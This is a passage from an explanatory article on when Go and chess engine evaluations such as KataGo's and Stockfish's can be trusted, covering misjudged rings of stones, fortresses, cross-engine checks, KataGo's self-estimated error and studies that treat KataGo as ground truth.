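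The method suits today's engines less well. Leela and KataGo predict results, and a win probability of 99% has almost no room to rise, even if the win is real. KataGo's evaluation can therefore look the same for a doomed ring as for an easy win. Stockfish's scores can still rise, but there seems to be no large test of the method with its current neural network.

How much an evaluation moves also depends on which depths a user compares. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) studied chess positions that an engine scores as level but in which one side reliably does better in human games. These positions differed from a comparison group in how much the evaluation varied over five depths from 12 to 28, but not in how much it changed between the last two. The study concerns human results rather than engine errors, but it is a reason to look at how an evaluation changed across all the depths, not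 just at the last step.

### Comparing engines

A user can easily check an evaluation by comparing it with a second engine's, which works best when the two engines were trained differently and use different search methods. In the April 2025 fortress, Stockfish scored White's position much higher than Leela did, and the gap was a reason to examine the position more closely.

Agreement between engines is weaker evidence that an evaluation is correct when the engines share weaknesses. Suppose two engines each misjudge one position in 1,000. Both would misjudge the same position about once in a million if their errors were unrelated, but about once in 2,000 if half of each engine's errors came from a shared weakness. Go engines share a weakness in judging rings of stones, and training Stockfish on Leela's scores could create shared weaknesses in chess.

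When engines disagree, the stronger one is not always right. In tests by Lan and colleagues, KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero. But when neither engine used search, adding up to two harmless stones made KataGo's evaluation differ from the judge's by at least 70 percentage points in 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero.

Disagreement between an older and a newer version of the same engine can also be a sign that an evaluation is unreliable. For example, KataGo networks from before and after the ring training should evaluate many rings differently. The comparison can't reveal a weakness that neither version has been trained to avoid.

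A human can also provide the second opinion. The Spectator notes that people can easily see that White has no way into the April 2025 fortress. People are much weaker than engines overall, but they make different mistakes, and they can often take just a moment to ask how the attacker will get in or to count a group's liberties.

### KataGo's estimate of its own error

Since 2021, KataGo's network has also predicted how wrong its evaluation is likely to be. The training target comes from the searches that KataGo runs over the next few turns of the same self-play game. If v(t) is the evaluation after search at turn t, KataGo computes the weighted average

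(1 − λ) · [v(t) + λ · v(t + 1) + λ² · v(t + 2) + …]

where λ is about 5/6 on a full-size board, so the average looks roughly six turns ahead. One output of the network predicts this average. Another predicts the squared difference between that prediction and the average the game produces. During a search, KataGo gives less weight to positions where the predicted error is large and more to those where it is small.

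The developers report that the estimate is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls once the fight is settled. Together with another change to the search, it made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger.

But the error is measured against KataGo's own later evaluations, not the true value. Suppose the evaluation of a doomed ring stays at 0.99 and then collapses to 0.01. Three turns before the collapse, the average of the later evaluations is 0.42, which is 0.57 below the current one, so the squared error is 0.32. The squared error is only 0.012 twelve turns before the collapse and 0.0007 twenty turns before. A network that had learned to predict these errors perfectly would give a strong warning only near the collapse. If the opponent in self-play never attacks the ring, the evaluation never collapses and the squared error stays close to zero throughout.

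The same method would do even worse in a chess fortress, where an engine's evaluation can stay wrong for dozens of moves, because the network would learn that such positions are unusually predictable. The error estimate also comes from the same network as the evaluation and is trained on the same games, so there is little reason to expect it to be reliable in positions missing from those games. KataGo's description of the method doesn't include a test on rings.

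KataGo also measures some errors during the search. When a deeper search contradicts the network's evaluation after a particular local sequence, KataGo records the difference. It then adjusts its evaluation of other positions in the search tree by 35% of the average recorded error if they share the last two moves and the same 5-by-5 pattern of stones. This gained 30 to 60 Elo points. The method helps when the same tactic appears in many branches, but the search must first find the refutation in one of them, and a large ring doesn't fit in a 5-by-5 area.

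Uncertainty can also guide training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) starts extra training games from positions with high uncertainty. It follows moves that ranked second in the search and combines the results of the different continuations, which makes the training targets less noisy. This could make self-play more varied, but it would add rings only if the positions that lead to them had high measured uncertainty.

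*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) covers engines on limited hardware, where a shallow search can't correct the network's errors. It proposes an explicit measure of uncertainty for rejecting unreliable evaluations, and criticises MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, for lacking one. To catch the errors described here, such a measure must rise when the network is confident but wrong. A measure that rises only in complicated fights would miss errors involving a quiet ring or a locked chess position.

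### Research that treats KataGo as the truth

Researchers who study human Go often treat KataGo's evaluations as ground truth. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, the 2026 study of tension mentioned earlier, calls KataGo its "evaluative oracle". It finds that tension in professional games has risen since 1980, peaking in the years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The researchers measure how KataGo's ownership predictions change when they add a random stone, using 100 visits for the original position and 10 for the new one. Lan and colleagues misled KataGo with extra stones in a similar setting, but they searched for the most misleading stones, while this study averages over five random ones and about 150 professional games for each four-year period. Doubling the visits hardly changed the results.

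The researchers also compared KataGo's ownership predictions with Leela Zero's in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games. The correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and the engines broadly agreed on which groups were alive even where they differed most. This check can find errors that only KataGo makes, but not errors that both engines share, such as misread rings.

KataGo's errors about vulnerable rings of stones probably matter little in a study of historical trends, because such rings are very rare in professional play. They would matter more in a study that selected positions where KataGo strongly disagreed with the human players. Most of those disagreements would be human mistakes, but the sample would also contain a disproportionate number of the rare positions where KataGo is wrong.
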